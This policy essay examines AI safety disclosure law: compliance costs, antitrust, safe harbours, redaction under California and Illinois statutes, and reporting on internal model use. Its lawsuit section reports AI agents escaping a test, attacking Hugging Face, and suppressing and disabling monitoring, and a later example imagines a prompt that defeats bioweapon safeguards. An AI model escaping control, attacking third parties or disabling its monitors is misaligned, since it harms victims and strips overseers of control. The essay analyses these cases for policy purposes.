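Most published cost estimates concern other kinds of rules. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that its proposed AI Act would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical "high-risk" system worth about €170,000, such as software that sorts job applications. Verification would add another €3,000 to €7,500. In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, estimated that a proposed duty to report cyber incidents would cost industry about $1.4 billion over 11 years, or about $4,400 for each of the roughly 316,000 organisations covered. Both estimates came from the bodies proposing the rules, and neither includes the work of writing a safety framework for a frontier model.

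A rough calculation gives a better idea of the burden on AI developers. Suppose compliance takes 20 full-time staff who cost $500,000 each, or $10 million a year:

| Developer | Cost of compliance as a share |
|---|---|
| $50 billion in revenue | 0.02% of revenue |
| $500 million in revenue, California's threshold | 2% of revenue |
| $50 million in revenue, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for "large" developers | 20% of revenue |

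A developer reaches the threshold for the last figure only if it has also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. For a developer that spent exactly that much, the $10 million would be about 3% of its average yearly AI spending.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies already produce much of the information for their own use, so the extra burden is mainly in sharing it. They advise governments to reduce that burden by designing good reporting forms and not asking for the same facts twice. This is convincing for test results but less so for a yearly outside audit, which creates new work. The work of compliance counts against disclosure because it takes time from other tasks. This matters most if the few people who can write a good safety report would otherwise be running safety tests.

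### When rivals exchange information

Disclosure can also harm customers by reducing competition between companies. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual suppliers charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping buyers would shop around. Prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year. The economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard concluded that publication had probably helped the suppliers coordinate.

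American antitrust law mainly covers agreements between competitors, and a statute that orders each developer to publish its own safety framework involves no such agreement. Safety disclosures also rarely contain prices. The antitrust risk is greater when developers exchange information privately, especially current prices, planned release dates or spare computing capacity. Courts usually consider an exchange's likely effect on competition, so old figures combined by a third party are safer to share than recent figures from named companies. Warnings about attacks are safer still, and in 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

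An agreement to slow down would be much riskier. If the leading developers agreed to delay their next models, customers would have less choice, and a court might not accept safety as a justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. Developers would therefore be wise to get legislation, or at least clear government approval, before exchanging monthly computing figures to support a joint slowdown.

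### The incentive not to investigate

If a company must publish whatever flaws it finds, it can avoid publishing them by not testing. Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 20% chance of finding a serious flaw. The flaw would eventually cost the company $50 million if it went undetected, but the company can fix it cheaply if the test finds it. Without a duty to publish, the company runs the test because it saves an expected $10 million.

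Now suppose that publishing the flaw would cost the company $45 million in lost sales and lawsuits. Finding the flaw then saves only $5 million, and the expected saving from testing falls to $1 million. That is less than the price of the test, so the company skips it. If the flaw would also do $300 million of damage to other people, the duty to publish has caused them an expected $60 million of harm.

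In a 2012 model by the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, compulsory disclosure is better for consumers given what companies already know. But companies investigate more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about bad results, and this can make voluntary disclosure better overall. The difference between the two rules disappears under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm its product does even if it was careful.

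Lawmakers can reduce the problem by requiring the test itself, though companies may then test badly. They can also increase liability for flaws that a standard test would have caught. Neither approach works well for open-ended investigations, such as searching old logs for incidents that nobody noticed at the time, because a law can't easily specify how thorough the search must be. Staff may also investigate but write less down, or hand the work to lawyers so that it stays privileged.

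### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

OpenAI investigated after its agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The review found that agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of two US government bodies, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, based partly on what the company had disclosed.

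In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office mainly argues that OpenAI misled the public. It alleges that the company promised robust monitoring and secure test environments but broke its own internal policies, and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped. OpenAI itself says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state brings one claim under California's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices and another for public nuisance, meaning harm to the community at large.

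Bonta uses OpenAI's own statements as evidence. The company told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He also cites two OpenAI publications, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

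OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and to the detailed technical and independent reports it had published. His claim that the problem is common has some support. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But this doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI had promised the public something better.

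The two sides also disagree about how open the company has been. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it has briefed Bonta's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, according to Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. The state disputes this, pointing to an agent's intrusion into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

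No court has ruled on any of these allegations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) also cautions that the company reported the 80 cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

Other developers could easily conclude that OpenAI would be better off if it had looked less closely. The number of incidents makes the state's case more striking, and a rival that never searched its logs has no such number to disclose. A company that publishes research on the weakness of its monitoring also gives a future plaintiff evidence that it knew of the danger and carried on. The two publications Bonta cites came out after July, so they can't show what OpenAI knew before the attack, but they do support his argument that the danger continues and that a judge should order changes.

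The penalties, however, may depend more on what OpenAI told the public than on how many incidents it found. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and it names two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, they would owe $400,000 together, which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million under the state's consumer protection laws for misleading statements about its pelvic mesh implants. This gives developers good reason to make accurate promises, but it may also give them some reason to keep those promises vague.

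Withholding facts also carries legal risks. The Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that the suit could produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other. Myrow notes that this depends on the case not settling before trial. A court could also make lawsuits less of a deterrent to candour by treating full and prompt disclosure as a reason for a lower penalty.

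### Safe harbours and the aviation system

A safe harbour rule protects people who report honestly from some of the legal consequences of what they report. The best-known example is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was set up after a 1974 airline crash near Washington exposed how little safety information people in aviation shared. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed.

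Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them, began a reporting programme in 1975 but handed the reports to NASA a year later because people were reluctant to confess to their regulator. NASA's analysts remove anything that could identify the reporter before they share the lessons.

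The system offers two protections. First, the FAA may not use a report, or information derived from it, to take enforcement action (FAA, 2021). Second, although the FAA can still act on a violation that it discovers in another way, a pilot who filed a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or licence suspension. This waiver covers only inadvertent violations that don't reveal a lack of competence, and it isn't available to anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system* (AINonline, 2007) explains that people may file as many reports as they like but can't use the waiver as often.

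The system mainly protects reports of near misses and minor mistakes, because it excludes crimes and accidents. NASA forwards reports of crimes to the FAA and the Justice Department, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

Reports to ASRS averaged about 400 a month at the start, reached 106,087 in 2023 and now generally exceed 10,000 a month, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA has received more than 2.3 million in total and issued over 8,150 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. This is good evidence that protection brings in reports, but weaker evidence that the reports prevent crashes, because flying became safer over the same period for many other reasons. Since filing is voluntary, the number of reports also can't show how common a hazard is. The pilots' association AOPA notes in *NASA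 ASRS Reports* that pilots often file to get the waiver.

Copying the system for AI companies would be difficult. It keeps a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often guess which company's agents had escaped. The system also protects individuals, so its closest equivalent would be a body that takes reports of near misses from a developer's employees.

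For companies, the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy is a better model. A company that finds a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and promptly fixes it can avoid the punitive part of the fine. The agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the law. Repeated violations and those that cause serious actual harm don't qualify.

### Whether immunity shields negligence

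Critics object that immunity would let a developer spend too little on monitoring, report each escape on time, and pay nothing. This objection is stronger for AI than for aviation. Careless pilots risk their own lives, so they have a strong reason to be careful even without fines. When an AI developer's agents escape, much of the damage may fall on third parties such as Hugging Face, so the developer's motive for care has to come more from legal liability.

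An AI safe harbour should therefore be narrower than a pilot's. It could waive penalties for a near miss that the developer reports fully and fixes, while leaving victims free to sue for compensation. It shouldn't cover serious harm, false public statements or repeats of the same failure. Under this rule, California couldn't have used OpenAI's self-reported near misses to seek penalties, but the state could still have sued over the Hugging Face attack and the company's assurances to the public. Because the waiver would require full reporting, OpenAI would also have had a reason to give Bonta the detailed list of incidents he says he lacks.

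Refusing developers all protection can also leave negligence unpunished, because they may report less and an agency can punish only what it learns about. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance can be low even where reporting is compulsory, as with bad reactions to vaccines, and suggest that safe harbours or other incentives can help.

### Whether disclosure laws compel speech

In the United States, developers can also argue that a disclosure law violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. Courts are more tolerant of rules about commercial information. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 case on lawyers' advertising, the government may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services. The requirement must be reasonably related to a legitimate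 purpose, such as preventing deception, and must not be unduly burdensome.

A federal appeals court was less tolerant in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. A California law required large social media companies to report to the state how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In September 2024 the court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment, because they went beyond describing a product and made companies take a position on what counts as hate speech or disinformation, which is a political controversy. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce them.

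Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has used a similar argument against California's training data law. It sued on 29 December 2025, three days before developers had to start posting summaries of their training data. It claimed that the law compelled speech, was too vague, and took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case went on, without finally deciding whether it is constitutional. He accepted that details of a dataset could be trade secrets in principle, but found that xAI hadn't shown that its own datasets, or its methods of cleaning them, were distinctive. The ruling suggests that a developer can't defeat a disclosure rule by asserting secrecy in general terms.

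The frontier AI laws seem safer from legal challenge than the social media law, because a developer writes its own framework and describes its own conduct. Dates, test methods and incident reports are mostly matters of fact. Requirements to assess catastrophic risk are more open to challenge, since experts disagree about how large the risk is and a developer may not believe it exists. Lawmakers could make a challenge less likely to succeed by asking which risks a developer tested for, how it tested and what it found, without making it endorse the state's view of how dangerous AI is.

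## Deciding who receives which information

Many of the harms of disclosure depend on who receives the information. A prompt that defeats a developer's safeguards is dangerous if published, but a tester who receives it in confidence can use it to check whether the developer's fix works. Whoever designs the rules therefore has to choose an audience for each piece of information, and there are several options between publication and secrecy.

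### Five possible recipients

The table compares the main candidates. The leak ratings are rough judgements about how many people would hold the information, how well they could protect it, and what they would gain by passing it on.

| Recipient | What it can do with the information | Chance of a leak | Whose interests it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Find errors, compare developers, press companies and legislators to act | Certain, because publication makes the information available to everyone | Many conflicting ones, including those of customers, journalists, campaigners and attackers |
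| Regulators | Investigate, seek fines, warn other agencies, propose new rules | Low to moderate | The public's by law, but also the government's own |
| Government testing institutes | Repeat and extend the developer's tests, sometimes using classified knowledge | Low | Their home government's, including its security services |
| Third-party evaluators | Test models and check a developer's claims | Low, though a small organisation may struggle to keep out a foreign spy | The public's in principle, but they often depend on developers for access |
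| Other developers | Look for the same flaw in their own models and copy good safeguards | Moderate to high | Their owners' |

A regulator may have the power to punish a developer without the skill to understand its technical reports. Testing institutes tend to have the skill but lack the power, as with Britain's AI Security Institute, which can test a model expertly but cannot order the developer to change it. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose four tests for a government body that receives sensitive information: whether it can protect the information, understand it, act on it, and do so impartially. They expect that building these abilities will take governments a lot of time and talent. In the meantime, different agencies could receive different information. Biological results could go to a biosecurity agency, for example.

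When a developer discloses a flaw in its model, other developers are the only recipients who can fix the same flaw in their own models. They are also the most likely to exploit commercial details, and private exchanges between rivals can break competition law. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, suggests sharing only what is necessary, or passing the information through a third party or a government.

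### A decision rule

For each fact, a designer can start with the developer alone and consider adding one recipient at a time. The extra benefit is whatever the new recipient can do that the existing ones can't. The extra harm has three parts:

extra harm = misuse by the recipient + (extra chance of a leak × damage from a leak) + harm from lost competition or faster racing

A recipient should get a fact if the extra benefit of sharing it with them is larger than the extra risk. The right audience is the widest one for which each added recipient still passes this test.

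Suppose a developer finds a way of wording requests that gets its hosted model past the safeguards against biological weapons work. The repair will take a month, and if the technique became public before then, the expected damage would be $100 million. For simplicity, the recipients themselves don't misuse the technique, and it doesn't help anyone build a better model, so only the risk of a leak counts. All the figures are invented:

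| Recipient of the full technique | Extra benefit | Extra chance of a leak | Extra harm | Share now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party evaluator | $8 million | 1% | $1 million | Yes |
| Government testing institute | $6 million | 1% | $1 million | Yes |
| Regulator | $1 million | 2% | $2 million | No |
| Other developers | $15 million | 10% | $10 million | Yes |
| The public | $5 million | 88% | $88 million | No |

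The public row shows 88% rather than 100% because there is already a 12% chance that the technique will leak from the three recipients who have it. Giving the technique to the regulator scores badly because the regulator can do most of its work with a summary of the flaw. The summary is a separate item with its own risks and benefits, and it can go to more people.

Whether the developer should publish the technique depends on how well the repair works. If the repair cuts the damage from a leak to $3 million, publishing adds about $2.6 million of expected harm and brings $5 million of benefit, so the developer should publish. Once the remaining damage reaches about $5.7 million, the developer should keep the technique from the public. The damage could easily exceed that if the repair blocks only some wordings or leaves other companies' models exposed.

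Whether to share the technique with other developers depends on whether their models have the same weakness. If it works on only one company's model, sharing it still carries the $10 million of expected harm without the $15 million benefit. The developer often won't know whether other models are vulnerable, so it makes sense to tell the testing institute first and let it try the technique on them.

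If a leak would do $1 billion of damage, a 1% chance of one means an expected harm of $10 million, which is more than the evaluator's $8 million benefit. Knowledge about a pathogen with no treatment could easily be this dangerous. But the developer could require the evaluator to work on its premises and take nothing away. If that cut the chance of a leak to 0.1%, the expected harm would fall to $1 million, which is less than the benefit, so the evaluator could see the information.

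Nobody can estimate these figures precisely, and a legislature can't calculate them separately for every fact. It has to set default audiences for broad categories of information and allow exceptions. The rule is most useful for choosing those defaults and for testing a developer's claim to an exception.

### What Kolt and colleagues propose

*Responsible Reporting* proposes setting such defaults through "differential disclosure", in which recipients get different amounts of detail about the same model. Governments would receive everything. Independent experts and participating developers would receive information about risks, incidents and safeguards, but not about how a company builds its models. An incident report to a rival would therefore describe the dangerous use but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. A developer could also send evidence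 of a dangerous capability to only some government agencies.

Belfield gives the example of a company that could state publicly whether its data-centre security is good enough to meet its commitments. It could then tell its government which of five standard security levels it has reached and what protections it uses. The company would thus inform the public of what it has promised while revealing very little to burglars and hackers.

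Kolt and colleagues admit that their categories overlap, since a method for making a model behave well can be both a safeguard and a commercial advantage. A bigger problem is that the categories seem to follow commercial sensitivity more closely than danger. In their biosecurity appendix, only governments would receive the list of biology-related training data, but rival developers and outside experts would also receive results showing whether a model can guide someone through making a controlled pathogen. Those results would probably do more harm if leaked, and rivals could learn from them that they are behind. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, which also employed two of the co-authors and has an obvious interest in who receives which information. Applying the decision rule to each fact would move some of those results to a smaller audience.

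Only developers that contribute information would receive any. This gives companies a reason to join and stops others from benefiting without contributing, but developers outside the scheme, who may be the most careless, would miss warnings. An exception would be sensible for an urgent flaw that affects many models.

Kolt and colleagues would also remove the developer's name from some damaging reports before sharing them with other developers and experts. Governments with good security would still receive the name so they could investigate. Kolt and colleagues concede that readers may be able to identify the developer from the tests described in the report. There are so few frontier developers that rivals could often guess which one it was. Combining several reports and releasing them later would hide the source better but delay the warnings.

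Developers may also refuse to take part unless their competitors do. The proposed remedy is for developers to commit together in advance, possibly backed by a bond that each pays before joining and gets back in instalments as long as it takes part in good faith. If the bond is $50 million and $10 million is returned at the end of each year, a developer that hides a failure risks losing $50 million in the first year but only $10 million in the fifth. Unless members top up their bonds, the incentive to disclose failures is weakest when their models are likely to be most capable. Someone also has to detect hidden failures and decide what counts as good faith.

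### Redaction in California and Illinois

The American state laws mostly apply differential disclosure by letting developers redact what they publish. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer make redactions that are "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses almost the same words.

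The permitted reasons for redaction don't include embarrassment, so a developer can't lawfully cut a failed test just because it looks bad. The Seoul commitments called for weighing the secrecy of commercial information against the benefit to the public, but neither law requires this. A developer can therefore redact a real trade secret even when outsiders badly need to know it.

In the published version, the developer must describe the "character and justification" of a redaction, as far as the reason for the secrecy allows. This appears to require an explanation for every cut, but the laws don't specify how detailed it must be. "We removed two paragraphs on how our filter recognises pathogen names, because they would help people avoid it" gives readers much more information than "trade secret". A developer might try to satisfy the rule with the shorter explanation, or with one general statement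 covering twenty cuts.

Neither state requires anyone to approve a redaction. The developer must keep the full text for five years, but California's law does not assign anyone outside the company to read it routinely. The Attorney General can seek a penalty when a developer fails to publish a compliant document, and could presumably demand the original then. But he would first need a reason to suspect that the redaction was improper, and the evidence for that may be in the redacted text.

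According to a California State Assembly analysis, 2025 committee amendments to SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits of AI developers from 2030, giving the auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law has no such requirement. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry, though this doesn't prove that lobbying removed the audits in particular.

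Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see everything it reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of published documents. To prevent leaks, the developer may make the auditor read these versions on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and impose a duty of confidence. The audit covers the entire section of the law that contains the redaction rule, so the auditor should also check whether the redactions were necessary.

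The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and the developer may redact the report even if they ask to see the original. A private auditor paid by the developer therefore sees more than the state does. This reduces the risk of a leak from the government, but the officials who enforce the law may not see the evidence behind a finding. They can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the National Law Review.

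On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations that would require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If the legislature adopts them, California could gain the outside reviewer that SB 53 lacks. Gillian Hadfield, one of the governor's four named advisers, also co-wrote *Responsible Reporting*.

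### Confidential filings and public summaries

The redaction rule doesn't cover the incident reports and internal-use summaries that developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES must protect the internal-use summaries from unauthorised access and may show them only to staff with a specific need to know. The developer has less need to redact a summary that stays secret, but it still decides how much to include.

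Members of the public can't use California's Public Records Act to obtain incident reports, internal-use assessments or employees' reports of wrongdoing, because SB 53 exempts them. The California Legislature justified the exemption by finding that these documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold the details of a weakness that attackers can still use. But the exemption has no end date and doesn't distinguish dangerous passages from harmless ones, so it also covers whole reports years after the developer has fixed the problem, which the Legislature's finding does little to justify.

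From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. SB 53 doesn't expressly require Cal OES to publish it. The Attorney General must produce a similar report about employees' disclosures.

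Neither report has to cover the internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn even how many developers submitted one. Illinois has similar exemptions, but its yearly report must also include whatever the agency considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. This lets officials discuss internal use in general terms, though the first report isn't due until January 2029.

An incident count is hard to interpret without context. A count of zero could mean that models behaved well, that developers monitored them badly, or that the legal definition was too narrow. Cal OES could add the number of developers that filed, the typical delay before they discovered an incident, and the number of reports that led to an investigation. Most of these figures would reveal little about any one company.

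### Objections to private disclosure

Attackers can steal secrets from a regulator as well as from a developer. In 2016 hackers broke into the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and traders used the stolen company results before they became public. A regulator that holds sensitive files from every frontier developer could be a more attractive target than any one company, and a single break-in would expose every developer's files.

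A regulator can best protect sensitive information by holding less of it. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose a government-run list of frontier models that would contain only the information needed for its purposes and be "pragmatically confidential and secure". They point out that the US government already keeps a database of organisations that handle dangerous pathogens, including who has access to the pathogens. Inspectors confirm the entries, and officials run background checks on key people. An AI regulator could similarly keep only summaries and send inspectors to read the most dangerous details at the developer's offices. Holding only summaries would make it harder to compare developers or reopen an old case, so this approach suits weapons-related details better than ordinary test results.

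The agency may also lack the staff or expertise to use what it receives. Cal OES manages disasters such as wildfires, and a 2026 analysis from the California Legislature found that 23 of the agency's reviews of past emergencies were still unfinished, some dating back to 2017. Its report on the 2018 Camp Fire appeared about seven years after the fire, according to a legislator's account in LAist. Cal OES told LAist that it was committed to streamlining its work while keeping its standards high. The legislator who introduced a bill to speed up these reviews blames the delays partly on ambiguous deadlines. SB 53 does set a clear date for the yearly AI report, but officials will still need the expertise to recognise a worrying test result.

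*How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an undated Mondaq guide for company lawyers, said Cal OES had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving out contact details in the meantime. It may have released the system since. Cal OES has also gained some expertise. Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, now works at Cal OES, according to the report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues.

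The same report shows why critics worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Another of its writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Such moves are normal in a small field and don't show that anyone acted improperly. But an official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to treat it gently, and if the filings are secret, outsiders can't tell whether he ignored a warning. Illinois reduces this risk by sending incident reports to both its emergency agency and its attorney general, so one can notice if the other does nothing. Sharing information with two offices also makes a leak more likely, which is probably worth accepting for a short incident report but not for the details of a working attack.

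A government may use a secret for its own purposes instead of to protect the public. Microsoft said that the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted British hospitals and many other organisations, used a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency. The agency had reportedly known for years about the Windows flaw that the tool exploited, and had kept it secret to use for spying. An AI incident report could describe a model that discovered a similar flaw. SB 53 lets California send incident reports to the federal government. Officials must "strongly consider" the risks first, but the law doesn't limit how the federal government may use the reports.

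Legislators could restrict the use of these reports to safety and law enforcement. That restriction would be hard to enforce inside an intelligence agency, so the developer should also tell the maker of the vulnerable software directly. Once the maker releases a fix, the vulnerability loses most of its usefulness to spies. A dangerous biological capability has no equivalent fix, which is another reason to share such details with as few agencies as possible.

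The hardest objection to answer is that the public can't judge what it never sees. California has had this problem with its own use of AI. A state law requires its technology department to report each year on high-risk automated systems in state agencies, and the first report found none. The underlying data, requested for a CalMatters opinion piece (2026), was a spreadsheet with the word "no" beside each agency. The piece found no evidence that the department had inquired further, and some agencies have since said that they do use such systems.

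Those writers found the weakness because the public-records law let them see the data behind the summary. Under SB 53, nobody could make an equivalent request for the incident reports behind the Cal OES summary. If every developer filed one vague paragraph, the yearly report might look much the same as if Cal OES had investigated each case carefully.

The legislature could address this by narrowing the exemption rather than publishing everything, which would be dangerous. It could make each incident report public after, say, two years unless Cal OES explains in writing why a particular passage is still dangerous. Until then, an auditor who answers to the legislature could read a sample of the confidential files and publish an opinion on whether Cal OES had followed up on them.

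## What to disclose before training, during internal use and at release

Suppose a developer starts training a model on 1 February, begins using it for its own research on 1 June and releases it on 1 November. Some facts about the model are worth a lot to rivals in February but very little by November, so rule designers have to decide when to disclose each fact, as well as to whom. Current rules focus on release. California's law, for example, counts a model as deployed only when someone outside the company can use it, so the main public report on this model would appear nine months after training began.

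### Before training

Belfield lists eight things a company could disclose before a large training run. He starts from the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to assess risks "before and during training" where appropriate. Disclosing these things should take little extra work, because a company has to settle most of them before it can plan such an expensive project.

| Fact | What outsiders could do with it | Belfield's position | A sensible default |
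|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Reserve staff for testing, prepare public services | Weigh the public benefit against the commercial cost | Government now, public at release |
| Computing power | See which legal thresholds apply, estimate capability | Weigh | Publish the threshold the model will cross, give the government the exact figure |
| Training data | Judge biological risks and protection against tampering | Weigh | Government now, a general description at release |
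| Expected capability and risk level | Prepare defences | Weigh | Publish expected weapons-related risk levels, keep expected AI research ability with the government until release |
| Plans for monitoring the model during training | Check that the company would notice a surprise | Share, but leave out anything that reveals a weakness | The same |
| Location, owner and power supply of the computing cluster | Confirm who is training what, estimate emissions | Weigh, and tell only the government whatever would increase risk | Publish what anyone can already see |
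| Security measures | Judge the risk of theft or sabotage | Publish only enough to show that the company meets its commitments | The same |
| Internal and outside evaluators, their resources and their time | Judge how serious the testing will be | Little objection to publication | Publish in full |

He comes closest to supporting full publication for the evaluators' names. Companies usually name them in system cards already, and there are so few evaluators that naming the ones a company has hired would hardly help an attacker choose a target. He is firmest about limiting disclosure of security details. The first four items and the cluster are the hardest decisions, and he leaves them to others, saying only that the costs and benefits "must be weighed against one another".

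The table limits disclosure of the dates and the expected research ability to the government until release, because these facts are the most likely to make rivals hurry. Secrecy about the cluster will probably become less useful as clusters grow. Belfield argues that a one-gigawatt cluster is really only economical for training and that satellite images can often reveal its power supply.

Several of these figures depend on one another, so an outsider who has all of them can check whether they fit. Suppose the developer says it will train for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The total is:

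100,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

If the developer has declared only 8 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold in the American laws, the total doesn't match the time available, because the cluster could do that much work in about 23 of the 90 days. The chips may spend the other 67 days on a different project, or the company may have understated the total to avoid regulation.

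The amount of training data provides a second check. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. With 3.1 × 10^26 operations and 30 trillion tokens, the model would have about 1.7 trillion parameters, which is plausible. With only 3 trillion tokens, it would need 17 trillion parameters, far more than that much text could usefully train. "Scaling laws", the regular relationships between a model's training inputs and its performance, also give a rough idea of how capable the model should be. If the company expects a much less capable model, it should explain why.

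A mismatch is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove dishonesty, because some designs use only part of the model for each token and later stages of training can use a lot of computing power without much new text. A careful liar could invent figures that fit together. The cluster is a useful check because outsiders can estimate its size from its buildings and electricity supply, without relying on the company.

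Readers can check the plan for outside evaluation in a different way, by comparing it with what happened. SecureBio had GPT-6.2 Astra for 22 days before OpenAI released the model. If OpenAI had published a plan before training that promised eight weeks of testing, everyone could have seen that it cut the testing short. Critics could have objected to a plan for three weeks while there was still time to change it.

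Few rules apply this early in development. Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10^25 threshold, and it may learn this before training starts. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring reports on the development of frontier models and computing clusters, on cybersecurity, and on tests for dangerous capabilities (Insurance Journal, 2024). In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind that proposal.

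Developers sometimes reveal training plans voluntarily. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. This shows that information about training schedules isn't always too sensitive to publish. But Anthropic had a reason to publicise the delay, which supported Amodei's call for a slower pace. A company that had brought its training forward would be much less likely to announce it.

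### Why reports at release miss internal risks

In the example, the developer uses the model internally for five months before the public receives a system card. During that time the model may write code, generate training data and help to evaluate other models. RAND, a policy research organisation, warns in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) that AI systems doing research inside a company have "insider-level access" to its most sensitive code, data and models, and that an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence future systems. If the developer never releases the model, a rule tied to release never requires a card.

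Capability can also rise without a new model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) argues for regulating developers instead of individual models, because a system's abilities depend on the model, the computing power it uses and its scaffolding (the software that gives it tools and organises its work). A developer could make last year's public model much better at research by connecting it to better tools and giving it more computing power for each task, all without releasing anything.

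Charnock and colleagues call a model internally deployed if it does "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core systems, even if customers can use the same model. Most earlier work used the term for models that only the developer can use. Charnock and colleagues' definition is better for a disclosure rule, because when a model rewrites the code that trains its successor, a mistake matters just as much whether the model is public or secret.

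It does make reporting broader. Nearly every AI company now uses AI to write code, and a rule that required a detailed report on each use would make the important reports hard to find. The duty to report should depend on how much a model can change things without a person checking its work.

### What developers could reveal about internal use

Charnock and colleagues sort the information into four categories:

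| Category | Examples | Main objection | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, scores on tests of research skill, share of internal AI use that runs on them | Rivals learn about new models and research plans | Tell regulators or auditors first, publish later or in summary |
| Usage | Tasks, how long models work without human steering, share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews | Reveals how the company works and may attract criticism | Publish an outline, give the details to trusted outsiders |
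| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, attempts to defeat it, scores on tests for misaligned behaviour | Exposes weaknesses | Publish general methods, restrict the specifics |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, who has access, planned responses to alarming behaviour | Embarrasses companies with weak procedures | Publish summaries, let outsiders review the rest in confidence |

The categories help because a company can look good in one while revealing little in another. For example, it could truthfully report that its internal model is no more capable than its public one, but leave out the added risk from now letting the model edit training code for hours without supervision.

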